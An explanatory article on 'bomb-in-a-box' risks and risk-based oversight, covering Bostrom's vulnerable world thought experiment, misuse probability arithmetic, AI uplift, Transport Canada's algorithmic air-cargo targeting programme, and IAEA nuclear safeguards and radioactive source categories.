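# Bomb-in-a-box scenarios and the risk-based oversight of AI

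## What a bomb-in-a-box scenario is

A bomb-in-a-box scenario is one in which an item is small and cheap, many people can obtain it, an inspector cannot easily tell it from the harmless items around it, and a single use causes very large harm. A kitchen knife meets every condition except the last. A nuclear warhead can cause that much harm, but only a few states can make one, so governments can concentrate on those states.

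The phrase comes from air-cargo security. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the ‘Bomb-in-a-Box’ Scenario* describes a pilot project in which Transport Canada, the federal transport department, used it in 2018 for a bomb hidden in a shipment. The same pattern can arise with AI systems, but there writers more often speak of "easy nukes" or of proliferation, the spread of a weapon to new holders.

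A trained AI model is a computer file, and copying it costs almost nothing. The same model can help a student with chemistry homework and, if it is capable enough, help a poisoner. The comparison is weaker on the fourth property, because a file harms nobody until someone acts on its output, often with materials and practical skill the file does not supply.

### The easy-nukes thought experiment

The best-known version of the problem is a counterfactual history in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933, after reading that Lord Rutherford had dismissed the idea of useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a bomb could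 have been made by arranging a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery in the right way.

Szilard can first try secrecy by asking the physicists most likely to find the effect to publish nothing about chain reactions, as the real Szilard did. Few will comply unless he tells them why, which would spread the secret to more people. Meanwhile, physics advances until any inventive science student can work out the method.

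Suppose he then persuades President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside guarded government laboratories. The government has to close university departments and dismiss their staff without explaining why, because an explanation would reveal the secret. Out-of-work physicists wonder what the danger could be, and some of them guess correctly. One tells a colleague to impress him. Another publishes in protest against the ban. Bostrom cites a real precedent for this protest. In the late 1970s, the American magazine *The Progressive* decided to publish secrets of the hydrogen bomb despite a legal challenge from the Department of Energy, and the article's writer argued that secrecy let the nuclear establishment do as it liked. Even if nobody in the United States reveals the secret, scientists abroad make the same discovery.

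The remaining option is to confiscate the materials. Bostrom thinks the political will for this would probably appear, but only after nuclear explosions in a few cities. No modern economy can give up metal. A government could ban glass and seize batteries, but broken glass would lie around the landscape for a long time and some people would hide their batteries. Enforcement would require paid informants, police raids on homes and execution on the spot. This is Bostrom's optimistic scenario. In his pessimistic one, order collapses and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

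Bostrom's story is a thought experiment, so it is not evidence that such a technology exists. He regards that as an open question, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that none does. The story is useful to a regulator because it shows why each measure fails. Secrecy and the research ban fail because the method is simple and others can rediscover it. Confiscation fails because the ingredients were everywhere before anyone knew they were dangerous. The outlook is quite different when the ingredients are scarce, as they are for real nuclear weapons. Bostrom counts nine states that have these weapons and no non-state group believed ever to have had one.

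### Type-1 vulnerability

Bostrom calls the general case a Type-1 vulnerability. It exists when some technology is "so destructive and so easy to use" that, by default, a small minority of people would very probably devastate civilization with it.

- The minority, which he calls the apocalyptic residual, consists of those who would act destructively even at high cost to themselves. Threats of punishment do not stop them.
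- "By default" means in a world like the present one, where police cannot reliably stop every individual or small group in advance, no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, and people's motives vary as widely as they now do.
- Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade.

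The harder a weapon is to make, the more destructive it must be to meet the definition. If anyone could make a portable thermonuclear weapon at the kitchen sink in an afternoon, the definition would plainly apply. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make a bulky device of a few kilotons, it might not, since most cities would probably escape. But it would apply if the same five people could spend that year making a biological agent that kills billions from one release. Only one group anywhere would need to succeed, and Bostrom notes that both the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda sought nuclear and biological weapons.

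In the nuclear cases, hundreds of people acting independently might destroy civilization by each destroying one city, so the wide availability of a weapon can matter as much as its power.

The category of bomb-in-a-box scenarios is broader than Bostrom's Type-1 technologies in that it includes harms below his threshold. An item that could kill everyone on an airliner, or shut down a region's hospitals, is already a regulator's problem. The category is also narrower, because the box hides its danger, which is part of what makes it difficult for an inspector, while a Type-1 technology need not look harmless.

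### The chance of at least one misuse

A short formula captures the effect of wide access. Let N be the number of people with access to the item, and p the chance that any one of them misuses it in a given year. The chance that one person does not misuse it is 1 − p. If people act independently, the chance that none of them does is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. The chance of at least one misuse in the year is therefore

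1 − (1 − p)^N.

Take p to be one in a million, purely as an illustration.

| People with access (N) | Expected misuses per year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | about 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | about 10% |
| 1 million | 1 | about 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | over 99.9% |

No one in the table becomes more dangerous from one row to the next. Bostrom uses a similar figure for a different quantity. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the undeterrable residual, which would be more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

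The formula also shows when screening people is worthwhile. A background check that halves p also halves the yearly risk if there are 1,000 holders, but with 10 million it lowers the chance of at least one misuse only from just under 100% to about 99.3%. The expected number of misuses still falls by half, from ten to five, which is a large gain if each does limited damage. The chance of at least one misuse is the right measure only where even one would be intolerable.

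Published models build on the same formula. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, Sotos (2017) estimates how long a technical civilization lasts once biotechnology gives thousands or millions of individuals the power to end it. He writes the chance of surviving y years as (1 − P)^(E·y), where E is the number of people or groups with that power and P is each one's yearly chance of using it. For a single year, this is the formula above. If P is one in a million and E is 10,000, the chance of survival falls to one half after about 69 years. The model holds E and P constant, which is a serious simplification for a technology that is still spreading.

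The same arithmetic applies to accidents. In *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, Klotz and Sylvester (2014) used an actual record of four undetected or unreported staff infections in 2,044 laboratory-years at registered American laboratories, a rate of about 0.2% per laboratory per year. At that rate, ten laboratories working for ten years have an 18% chance of at least one escape.

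Their paper also shows how strongly the result depends on p. The first official risk assessment for a planned animal-disease laboratory in Kansas implied a yearly risk of 2.4%, which would raise the result from 18% to 91%. The Department of Homeland Security later cut its estimate for the same laboratory to 0.11% over fifty years, which would lower the result for the ten laboratories to about 0.2%. The National Research Council committee overseeing the assessment called the lower estimate overly optimistic and unsupported. The results vary this widely even for a hazard with a documented history, which deliberate misuse of a new technology usually lacks.

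### Where the assumptions fail

The simple formula assumes that people act independently, that they all have the same p, and that every attempt succeeds. Each assumption is false to some degree, and the errors do not all bias the result in the same direction.

Bostrom expects that after a first attack, everyone would know that such an attack was possible, and more people would consider it. Because people copy one another, attacks would then come in clusters. For the same average p, clustering makes a year without any attack more likely, but it also makes bad years worse.

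The probability p also varies from person to person, and Sotos holds that this variation makes the odds worse. That is correct if the average stays the same, although the effect is small unless a few people are very likely to attack. Uncertainty about a p that everyone shares has the opposite effect. Suppose a regulator thinks p is equally likely to be zero or two in a million. The average is still one in a million, but with 10 million holders the chance of at least one misuse is about 50%, because there is a 50% chance that nobody would ever attack. The near-certainty in the last row of the table therefore depends on knowing p.

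The chance of a successful misuse depends most on how often attempts fail. If only one attempt in a hundred succeeds, that chance falls from near-certainty to about 10% among 10 million holders. It also depends on who is trying. In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) ask whether many weakly equipped actors or a few powerful ones pose the greater biological risk. They treat an attack as a chain of steps that must all succeed, and assume that most actors have few resources while a small number have a great many.

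Suppose a weak actor has a 50% chance of completing each step in such a chain, a strong actor has a 95% chance, and there are a hundred weak actors for every strong one. Over ten steps, a weak actor succeeds about once in a thousand tries and a strong one about 60% of the time, so the strong actor is the more likely culprit. Over two steps, the figures are 25% and 90%, so the culprit is much more likely to be one of the weak actors. *Who Should We Fear More* similarly finds that the expected perpetrator is a powerful actor, but that weaker ones quickly overtake as the number of necessary steps falls. A tool that carries out steps for its user can therefore change which actors a regulator has to worry about.

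Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, thinks the large number of possible actors matters little for the worst biological weapons. (He reads Sandberg and Nelson as placing most of the danger with weak actors, which is not what their abstract reports.) He argues that how a new organism spreads depends far more on its hosts and surroundings than on its own genes, so its designer cannot calculate the spread and has to test it in the real setting or something very close to it. He estimates that this step is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the earlier ones, and concludes that only a well-resourced group that means to do harm could manage it. This would make p close to zero for nearly everyone in N.

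Montague arrived at that multiplier by reasoning, as he has no measurements, and he allows an important exception for smallpox, a known disease that an attacker could plausibly obtain only by synthesis. The argument also doesn't apply to weapons that an attacker can test cheaply in private, which would include a good deal of malicious software. But it does show that the right questions to ask about any proposed bomb in a box are which step is hardest and whether the item removes it.

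### Risk-based oversight and its terms

A regulator facing millions of items cannot examine them all with equal care. Under risk-based oversight, it spends effort in proportion to the likelihood and severity of harm. Transport Canada (2018) described its reform as a move from "inspection-based oversight" to this approach. In practice, a regulator sorts items or firms into tiers by risk, and the same duties apply to everything in a tier. A threshold is the measured value at which an item moves into a stricter tier, such as a quantity of explosive or, for an AI model, a score on a test of dangerous skills.

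Risk tiers save effort only if the measured risk matches the actual danger. A regulator will put a dangerous item that looks harmless in the lowest tier, where it gets the least attention. Hidden danger is therefore a harder problem for risk-based oversight than great destructive power, which a regulator can usually see and put in the top tier.

Many of the items concerned are dual-use, meaning they can be used for both good and harm. Information can be dual-use too. *Unmet Expectations*, a survey of life scientists, follows the World Health Organization in treating the publication of research that makes misuse easier as a separate risk from laboratory accidents and the deliberate misuse of a laboratory's material. Banning a dual-use item also takes it from its legitimate users, who are normally the great majority.

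For AI, the central quantity is uplift, which is how much a tool raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task. If someone has a 1% chance of success with textbooks and a search engine, and a 3% chance when they also use an AI model, the uplift is two percentage points. A model that only repeats the textbooks provides no uplift, even if its answers look alarming.

A tool can also change how often people try and how much damage they do. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) splits risk into the number of actors, the number of attempts, the probability of success and the damage per attack. In its models all four contribute to the increase from AI, with no single one dominant, but the paper advises against using its exact numbers for decisions. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) combines similar quantities into an expected harm, a sum over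 the different routes to an attack:

expected harm = Σ (s × q × N₀ × P × H).

For each route, N₀ is the baseline volume of opportunities for attack, q is the additional volume that AI makes possible relative to that baseline, P is the probability of success, and H is the harm per successful attack. The term s is exposure, which depends on how the developer releases the model.

Releasing a model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model, matters because whoever has them can run the model. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can refuse requests, close accounts and withdraw the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter, and nobody can recall them afterwards. In the misuse formula, publishing the weights permanently raises N from the number of the company's customers to the number of people with suitable hardware.

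### Five points at which a regulator can act

An attack needs materials, a method and someone able to use both. It also has to escape notice and get past the target's defences. A regulator can intervene at any of these five points. Bostrom lists several of these interventions and suggests that only surveillance points towards a general solution.

- The ingredient. If the weapon needs something scarce, the regulator can guard, count and license it. This keeps N small. It does nothing where the ingredient is already as common as glass.
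- Knowledge. Researchers can withhold a method, or a government can classify it. Bostrom regards this as a stopgap at best, because others may rediscover what the first discoverer kept quiet, but a delay can give time to prepare something else.
- Access. The regulator can decide who may buy, hold or use the item, and check those people first. This lowers N, and it lowers the average p if the checks keep out the likeliest attackers.
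- Detection. Inspectors can look for the dangerous item among the harmless ones, or for signs that someone is preparing an attack. Fewer attempts then succeed. Bostrom's questions about surveillance apply here too: how long the preparations take, how visible they are, and whether anyone can distinguish them from lawful behaviour.
- Defence. Vaccines, software repairs and stronger buildings reduce what an attack achieves. Sotos counts defence as a reduction in E, since someone whose weapon no longer works has lost the power to do the harm. For some weapons there may be no adequate defence, and Bostrom suggests that nuclear explosives could be among them.

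## Sorting by risk: the air-cargo programme behind the phrase

Air cargo suits risk-based oversight unusually well. Every shipment has a named sender and recipient and must pass through an airline before it can endanger a flight, and the airline can hold it while somebody asks questions. Transport Canada's Pre-load Air Cargo Targeting programme uses these facts to pick out a few shipments to check more closely for hidden bombs, with very little effect on the rest. AI is only the inspector's tool here. It reads cargo records and flags some for an official.

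### From the Yemen parcels to a legal duty

On 29 October 2010, authorities found explosive devices in air-cargo packages on their way from Yemen to the United States. According to the Canada Gazette's *Regulations Amending the Canadian Aviation Security Regulations, 2012 (Air Cargo)* (2024), the legal notice that made the Canadian programme mandatory, intelligence led to the interception, and without it one device could have detonated in Canadian airspace on the way to Chicago. Because authorities relied on intelligence, the case that prompted the programme left open whether anyone could have picked out the parcels from their paperwork.

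Several governments decided to try examining the records of each shipment before loading, while continuing to screen cargo. Canada began a pilot on 1 October 2012, which Transport Canada and the border agency ran together until the agency withdrew in 2018. Several airlines and two freight forwarders volunteered, representing 10% to 15% of the cargo bound for Canada. They emailed their data to an analyst, who assessed it by hand. The government had planned an 18-month pilot but kept extending it because independent reviewers judged the method effective.

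A voluntary scheme leaves the cargo of every airline that stays out unassessed. Airlines also told the department that they would leave the pilot if it did not become law. Since 1 April 2025 the duty has applied to every carrier that flies cargo into Canada. The department counts 141 such carriers since 2010, about 25 of them Canadian.

### What happens to a shipment

The procedure has tiers, and most shipments never leave the lowest.

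1. Before loading, the airline sends eight pieces of information: the shipper's name and address, the recipient's name and address, a description of each piece, the number of pieces, the total weight and the air waybill number.
2. The department's system confirms receipt, normally within seconds, and an algorithm assesses the risk that the shipment contains a bomb or another threat.
3. If the algorithm flags something, an official decides what to do. The mildest step is a request for information, such as a packing list.
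4. The official can also request screening. The airline must then examine the cargo and report the method and the result before the flight leaves.
5. In the worst case the official issues a "Do Not Load" notice, and the cargo may not fly unless someone resolves the threat and the airline submits the shipment again.

An airline that fails to screen when told to, or that carries forbidden cargo, faces a penalty of up to C$25,000. The penalty for failing to supply information is up to C$10,000. The department normally starts with a verbal or written warning, but an airline that repeatedly violates the rules can lose its permission to operate in Canada.

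Officials decide whether to question, screen or stop a shipment, but only if the algorithm has flagged it. Nearly all cargo goes unflagged and proceeds without an official's review. If the algorithm fails to flag a shipment containing a bomb, no official will review that shipment.

The rules also make some concessions to speed. An airline may load and fly a shipment once it has the confirmation of receipt, provided no request or notice is outstanding, even if the assessment is not complete. The department sends a second message when the assessment is complete, but airlines need not wait for it, and some told the department that waiting should not be compulsory. Transport Canada also considered setting a fixed deadline before departure and requiring three further pieces of information, but it dropped both ideas. Express couriers could not have met the deadline, and airlines thought the extra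 information too burdensome given how rarely the department asks for more. The programme does not cover mail or passengers' baggage.

### How few shipments the pilot disturbed

By October 2024 the pilot had assessed more than 2.74 million shipments. Officials had sent 921 requests for information, about one for every 2,971 shipments, and 8 requests for screening, about one for every 342,000. They had never issued a Do Not Load notice.

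These figures are the best argument for the approach, because they mean an honest shipper will almost never notice the programme. From them, the department projects that Canadian airlines will receive about 147 requests for information a year and one or two for screening. An employee needs on average six and a half minutes to answer a request for information and ten minutes to answer one for screening, so the total cost of answering comes to $6,551 over ten years.

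It is less clear how many shipments the department examined more closely. In the Canada Gazette, Transport Canada also puts the share of low-risk shipments at approximately 99%. Taken literally, that means about 27,000 were not low-risk, or thirty for each request for information, and analysts must have cleared nearly all of them without contacting the airline. Alternatively, 99% may be a loose rounding of 99.97%. The difference matters to anyone planning the workload of a mandatory programme.

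The total is also hard to reconcile with Transport Canada's 2018 summary of the AI trial, which reported an average of 900,000 shipment messages a year over the previous five years. That makes 4.5 million messages in five years, compared with 2.74 million assessed shipments in twelve years. Airlines send one or two messages per shipment, which explains part of the gap. The rest may be messages that nobody had time to assess.

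### Training an algorithm without bombs

That backlog was the reason for bringing in AI. One employee reading a message a minute, a pace the department called unrealistic, would have read less than 10% of a year's messages. Matching the teams in the United States or Europe would have meant hiring 24 to 36 people.

The trial ran in two steps, which the OECD page describes in the department's own words. The first, finished in April 2018, used two kinds of machine learning. In unsupervised learning, the developers hid the outcomes of past assessments and let the program look for patterns among the messages, such as groups of similar shipments. In supervised learning, they gave it both the messages and the outcomes so it could learn which features went with a judgement of higher risk. The second step, in May 2018, applied language processing to the free-text parts of the messages to try to attach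 a risk label automatically.

Supervised learning needs examples of what it is meant to find, and there are hardly any records of shipments with bombs in them. The outcomes in the training data were staff assessments of ordinary cargo, so a program trained on them learns to flag what an analyst would have flagged. This extends the analysts' judgement to far more shipments, which is useful if that judgement is good, but it cannot show whether the judgement was right. The department acknowledged the problem and planned to construct other measures of performance.

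Its best-known claim for the trial is that AI would "increase safety and security 15-fold" because the system would assess every message. This implies that analysts had been assessing about one message in fifteen. The figure measures only coverage, so a program that read every message but recognised no bombs would score the same. The program would find fifteen times as many bombs only if it recognised them as well as the analysts did and the analysts had been choosing messages at random. If they had started with the most suspicious messages, the gain would be smaller.

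The labour saving is easier to believe. Transport Canada expects four employees to handle the analysis for all carriers, because the new system takes in the data automatically and does the first sorting.

### The base-rate problem

The base rate is the share of truly dangerous items among all the items examined. When it is very low, even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one shipment in 10 million contains a device, that the algorithm flags a device 90% of the time, and that it wrongly flags one harmless shipment in 3,000. The last figure is close to the pilot's rate of requests for information. The other two are guesses. Among 10 million shipments, the expected numbers are:

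| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a device | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Harmless | 3,333 | 9,996,666 | 9,999,999 |

The chance that a flagged shipment contains a device is 0.9 divided by 3,333.9, or about 1 in 3,700. An official who treated a flag as proof of guilt would therefore be wrong almost every time. An official who dealt with one flag every working day would wait about fifteen years on average to find a device, and staying alert for that long would be hard.

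Yet the sorting greatly improves the chance of finding the device. If inspectors opened the same number of shipments at random, that chance would be about 1 in 3,000. When the algorithm chooses the shipments, it is 90%, provided the inspection never fails. Risk-based oversight can therefore make sense even when nearly all its alarms are false, because an alarm only has to justify the next, slightly more demanding check.

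A second tier improves the odds further. In the pilot, officials requested screening about once for every 115 requests for information. Suppose that the answers clear all but one in 115 of the harmless flagged shipments, and that nine out of ten flagged devices still look suspicious afterwards. About 29 harmless shipments then go for screening, along with an expected 0.81 devices, so the chance that any one of the screened shipments is dangerous rises to roughly 1 in 37. However, the overall detection rate falls from 90% to 81%, because each tier adds another chance of missing the device.

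The example depends on the assumed 90% detection rate, and nobody knows the true rate. If the algorithm caught only one device in ten, officials would still receive about 3,333 flags, and their daily work would look the same. The pilot's record cannot settle the question either. At one device in 10 million shipments, there is a 76% chance that 2.74 million shipments contained none, so we would expect the pilot to find no bombs whether the algorithm was excellent or useless. Testers could insert invented records modelled on known plots and count how many the system flags, but this would measure its performance only against attacks that somebody has already thought of. The same calculations apply to companies that screen the users of AI systems for rare malicious ones.

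### What the programme costs, and what it would have to prevent

Transport Canada puts the cost of the mandatory programme at $769,813 a year, of which the government pays about $644,000 and Canadian airlines the rest. It weighs this against a loss like the 1988 bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, which killed 270 people. At the value the government places on a statistical life, a loss of that size in Canada would come to $2.47 billion.

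Dividing the second figure by the first gives about 3,200, so the programme pays for itself if it prevents one such loss in 3,200 years. This is equivalent to lowering the yearly chance of a Lockerbie-scale bombing by about 0.03 percentage points.

That threshold seems very low. Whether the programme meets it depends on how likely such a bombing was to begin with and what share of bombings the programme would stop.

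| Yearly chance of a Lockerbie-scale loss without the programme | Share of such losses it must prevent to break even |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 31% |
| 1 in 3,200 | all of them |
| 1 in 10,000 | cannot break even |

The department says in the Canada Gazette that it lacks the data for a break-even analysis, because past incidents are too few to quantify the baseline risk and the programme's effect on that risk is uncertain. It still believes that the benefits will exceed the costs, because a single incident would be so expensive. That judgement is reasonable given the uncertainty, but the 3,200-year figure is not evidence that the programme works.

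The inputs are also incomplete. The yearly cost leaves out $2.52 million that the government had already spent on the computer system. Spreading that sum over the same ten years would shorten the break-even period to about 2,200 years. The estimate also omits the costs of foreign airlines, which make up 116 of the 141 carriers. On the benefit side, the $2.47 billion covers only deaths, but a bombing would also destroy an aircraft, injure people and disrupt air traffic.

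Another weakness is that almost any precaution passes a test like this. Canadian airlines are expected to bring in 4.4 million shipments over the ten years. If an employee spent ten minutes screening each one, at the hourly wage the department uses, the wages would total about $41 million, or $4.1 million a year. Preventing one bombing like Lockerbie in 600 years would cover that, so screening everything passes the test too. The size of the possible loss therefore cannot by itself justify sorting shipments over inspecting them all. The case for sorting has to rest on the costs of full inspection that the wage figure omits, mainly equipment and delays to millions of harmless shipments, and on evidence that sorting finds most of what full inspection would.

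### The record since April 2025

That evidence is still missing, as no count of flags, requests or threats found under the mandatory programme has come to light. Transport Canada's *Quarterly Financial Report* (2025) lists a $1 million increase in funding for the programme, which confirms only that the government is paying for it.

Transport Canada is extending this general approach. Its *2026–27 Departmental Plan* (2026) promises faster and more risk-based oversight with better data and digital tools, and wider use of AI, alongside spending cuts that will remove about 607 full-time posts by 2028–29. A regulator losing staff has good reason to sort by risk, but the cuts also make a bad sorting rule more harmful, since fewer people will be left to come across what it misses.

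Transport Canada has published an assessment of the algorithm itself, the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2024), on the government's open-data site. Canada requires one for automated systems that federal departments use in decisions. *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024) explains that a department answers a questionnaire about its own system, each answer earns points, and more points mean stricter requirements. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* keeps two scores, one for the risks that the automation creates and one for how well the department manages them.

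Canada thus sorts its own AI systems into tiers by risk, much as the cargo programme sorts parcels, but the risks are different. The questionnaire's topics include privacy, audit trails and how people can challenge a decision. These are proper concerns for a system that handles senders' names and addresses, and a separate review, Transport Canada's *Privacy Impact Assessment Summary for the Pre-load Air Cargo Targeting Program*, rates the privacy risks it identified as low. But a system could score well on either assessment whatever its detection rate. Kaye also warns that people can misread such scores, particularly where the documentation is thin.

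### The incendiary parcels of 2024

In July 2024, parcels containing incendiary devices caught fire at cargo depots in Leipzig and Birmingham. The US Transportation Security Administration issued a directive in late August, and Canada had followed with its own rule by 9 September (Blackann, 2024, *Transport Canada tightens security on cargo imports*).

Canada barred aircraft from accepting cargo from 55 European and Central Asian countries unless the sender had an established business relationship with the airline, the freight forwarder or their known agent, according to *New measures affecting commercial air cargo*, a notice from the customs brokers' society CSCB. Mail was exempt. The society warned its members to expect lower volumes and more cancelled shipments.

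The rule still sorts cargo by risk, but it uses two facts, where the cargo comes from and who sends it, instead of a score. It also bans a whole category of shipments, while the cargo programme would have led to questions about only a few. Nearly everyone turned away must have been harmless. But the department could impose the rule within weeks, airline staff could apply it without an algorithm, and it did not depend on anyone recognising a suspicious parcel from its description. A categorical rule can also be introduced after the first attack of a new kind, whereas an algorithm trained on analysts' past judgements has no particular reason to flag a kind of attack that those analysts had never met.

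It can also fail in ways that a score might not. A rule based on business relationships depends on how well airlines and forwarders check customers before treating them as established, and it doesn't protect against an established customer whose supply chain someone has penetrated. A list of countries covers only the places where the authorities expect the next parcel to start.

The episode is weaker evidence against the cargo programme than it seems. The parcels burned in European depots, and nothing indicates that the Canadian algorithm assessed them. In September 2024 the programme was also still a voluntary pilot, and carriers would not be legally required to send their data for nearly seven months, so Transport Canada could not have relied on it to cover most of the cargo from those 55 countries. The ban may have been a substitute for a system that was not yet fully in place. A better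 test would be whether the department imposes another ban after the next attack, now that every carrier has to send its data.

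## Controlling the scarce ingredient: nuclear and radioactive material

Transport Canada has to recognise a bomb from a few lines of paperwork. If a weapon needs an ingredient that few people can obtain, a government can guard that ingredient and need not recognise the finished weapon or work out who wants to build one.

People who favour this approach for AI usually point to nuclear weapons. The principle of the atomic bomb has been public since 1945, yet very few states have one. Advocates argue that the scarcity of nuclear material held everyone else back.

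Controlling an ingredient works only if every practical route to the weapon requires it. Otherwise, attackers will take another route. The ingredient must also be hard to make in secret, and inspectors must be able to find and measure it. Lawful users must still be able to use it, because few governments would keep up a control that closed their hospitals or power stations.

### Why fissile material is easy to guard

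A nuclear bomb releases energy by splitting heavy atoms in a chain reaction. Very few materials can sustain one, and the two that matter most are uranium-235 and plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up less than 1% of natural uranium. The rest is nearly all uranium-238, which is chemically the same, so separating the two takes a large, specialised enrichment plant. Plutonium hardly occurs in nature. A reactor produces it inside uranium fuel, and a separate plant must then extract it from the spent fuel, which is dangerously radioactive.

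Producing nuclear material is slow, expensive and hard to hide. Because the material is radioactive, instruments can identify it, and inspectors can look for traces in samples from around a plant. They can also keep accounts of it, because a kilogram of plutonium cannot be copied. If a store is short, the missing amount is somewhere else or somebody measured it wrongly.

### How safeguards work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, carries out checks, called safeguards, that states use nuclear material only for the purposes they have agreed to. Most states must accept safeguards under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any and accept safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. In return, the treaty protects their right to nuclear energy. Suppliers may not send them fissionable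 material, or equipment designed to produce it, unless safeguards will apply to the material.

The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) describes the procedure. The state first declares what nuclear material it has and where, and it supplies design information for a new facility as soon as it decides to build one. Operators then keep accounts of what they receive, ship, produce and lose. Inspectors compare the accounts with the state's reports, count and measure the material, and take samples for analysis. Between visits, seals and surveillance equipment help inspectors tell whether anyone has moved the material. The IAEA reports its conclusions every year.

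To plan this work, the agency has to decide how much missing material would matter, which it measures in significant quantities. A significant quantity is the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235). In less enriched uranium it is 75 kg of uranium-235, or about 10 tonnes of natural uranium. The figures allow for losses during manufacture, so they differ from the critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction. At each facility, inspectors aim to be able to conclude that nobody has diverted one significant quantity or more during an accounting period.

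The agency also considers how quickly someone could turn the material into metal parts for a bomb.

| Starting material | Estimated time to finished metal parts |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days |
| Their pure compounds, such as oxides | 1 to 3 weeks |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1 to 3 months |
| Uranium with less than 20% uranium-235, or thorium | 3 to 12 months |

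These estimates assume that the necessary plants already exist and that someone has tested the process. They give the agency a reason to check some materials more often than others, since a yearly inspection would come far too late for plutonium metal. This is risk-based oversight, with risk measured by the time left to react.

Somebody could also remove the material little by little. Eight kilograms over a year is 22 grams a day, and a large plant never measures its material perfectly. If a plant handles 2,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 20 kg, or two and a half significant quantities. A theft smaller than that could go unnoticed if inspectors relied on the accounts alone, so they also use seals, surveillance and checks on the plant's design.

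A more basic weakness of accounts is that they cover only the material the accountant knows about. Before the 1990s the IAEA concentrated on declared facilities. It then discovered undeclared material and activities in some states whose agreements covered all their nuclear material. In response it drew up the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors more information and wider access in the states that adopt it. The agency now tries to verify that a declaration is complete as well as correct. Checking completeness is much harder, because inspectors have to look for undeclared material or activities that may not exist.

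Some gaps in safeguards are deliberate. Full safeguards start only when uranium is pure enough to make fuel or to enrich, so they do not apply to mining. A state may also withdraw material from safeguards for a military use that the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows, such as submarine propulsion, if it makes an arrangement with the IAEA. The IAEA says absolute assurance is impossible, so it offers credible assurance and hopes the risk of early detection will deter states from cheating.

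Safeguards also don't apply equally to all states. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the agency's conclusions for India, Israel and Pakistan covered only the items under safeguards, and those for China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States covered only selected facilities. Bostrom counts nine states with nuclear weapons, including these eight. Safeguards are therefore a way to limit how many more states acquire nuclear weapons, but they do little about the states that already have them.

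The small number of nuclear-armed states is consistent with the advocates' case but does not show how much inspection contributed. Bomb material is so difficult to make that most groups would have failed even without inspectors. Alliances, treaties and the fear of sanctions or attack have discouraged states that could have made it. A regulator who applied the same inspections to an ingredient that was easy to make could not expect the same result.

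### Sorting radioactive sources by danger

A sealed radioactive source is a closer parallel to the bomb in a box. It is a capsule of radioactive material that can be small enough to carry in a pocket. Hospitals use them to treat cancer, and factories use them to inspect welds or measure the level in a tank. These sources cannot produce a nuclear explosion, but a strong one can kill a person who stays near it, and someone who doesn't recognise the capsule may not know it is dangerous.

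Most radioactive sources could never seriously injure anyone, so guarding them all like plutonium would be pointless. The IAEA's *Categorization of Radioactive Sources* (2005) therefore sorts them into five categories. The system starts with the source's activity, A, which is the number of atoms that decay each second. Activity is measured here in terabecquerels (TBq), with one TBq equal to a trillion decays per second.

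Activity alone is a poor guide to danger, because different materials emit different kinds of radiation and behave differently in the body. The IAEA therefore divides a source's activity, A, by a D-value, the activity at which that material could kill or permanently disable someone if it were not under control. To calculate D, its experts considered, among other situations, a person carrying the bare source in the hand for an hour or in a pocket for ten hours, and a fire or explosion that scattered the material. D is the lower of the values for direct exposure and for scattering.

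Dividing activity by D-value can place sources of equal activity in very different categories. One terabecquerel of cobalt-60, with a D-value of 0.03 TBq, has a ratio of about 33 and belongs in Category 2. One terabecquerel of tritium, with a D-value of 2,000 TBq, has a ratio of 0.0005 and belongs in Category 5, the lowest.

| Category | A/D | Typical sources | Danger if unshielded |
|---|---|---|---|
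| 1 | 1,000 or more | Sterilisation plants, radiotherapy machines | Probably fatal within minutes to an hour |
| 2 | 10 to under 1,000 | Industrial radiography | Possibly fatal within hours to days |
| 3 | 1 to under 10 | High-activity industrial gauges | Possibly but improbably fatal within days to weeks |
| 4 | 0.01 to under 1 | Static eliminators, bone-density scanners | Permanent injury very unlikely |
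| 5 | Under 0.01, but above the exempt level | X-ray fluorescence devices | No permanent injury |

The description of Category 1 comes from *Categories of radiation sources*, a page by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses these materials in much of the United States.

Only some of the boundaries follow from the definition of D. Serious injury becomes possible at a ratio of 1, and at 10 a fairly short exposure could be life-threatening. The IAEA set the boundaries at 1,000 and 0.01 using professional judgement and the record of past accidents. It also chose the number of categories by judgement. Too few categories would lead countries to subdivide them in different ways, and too many would imply a precision that nobody could justify.

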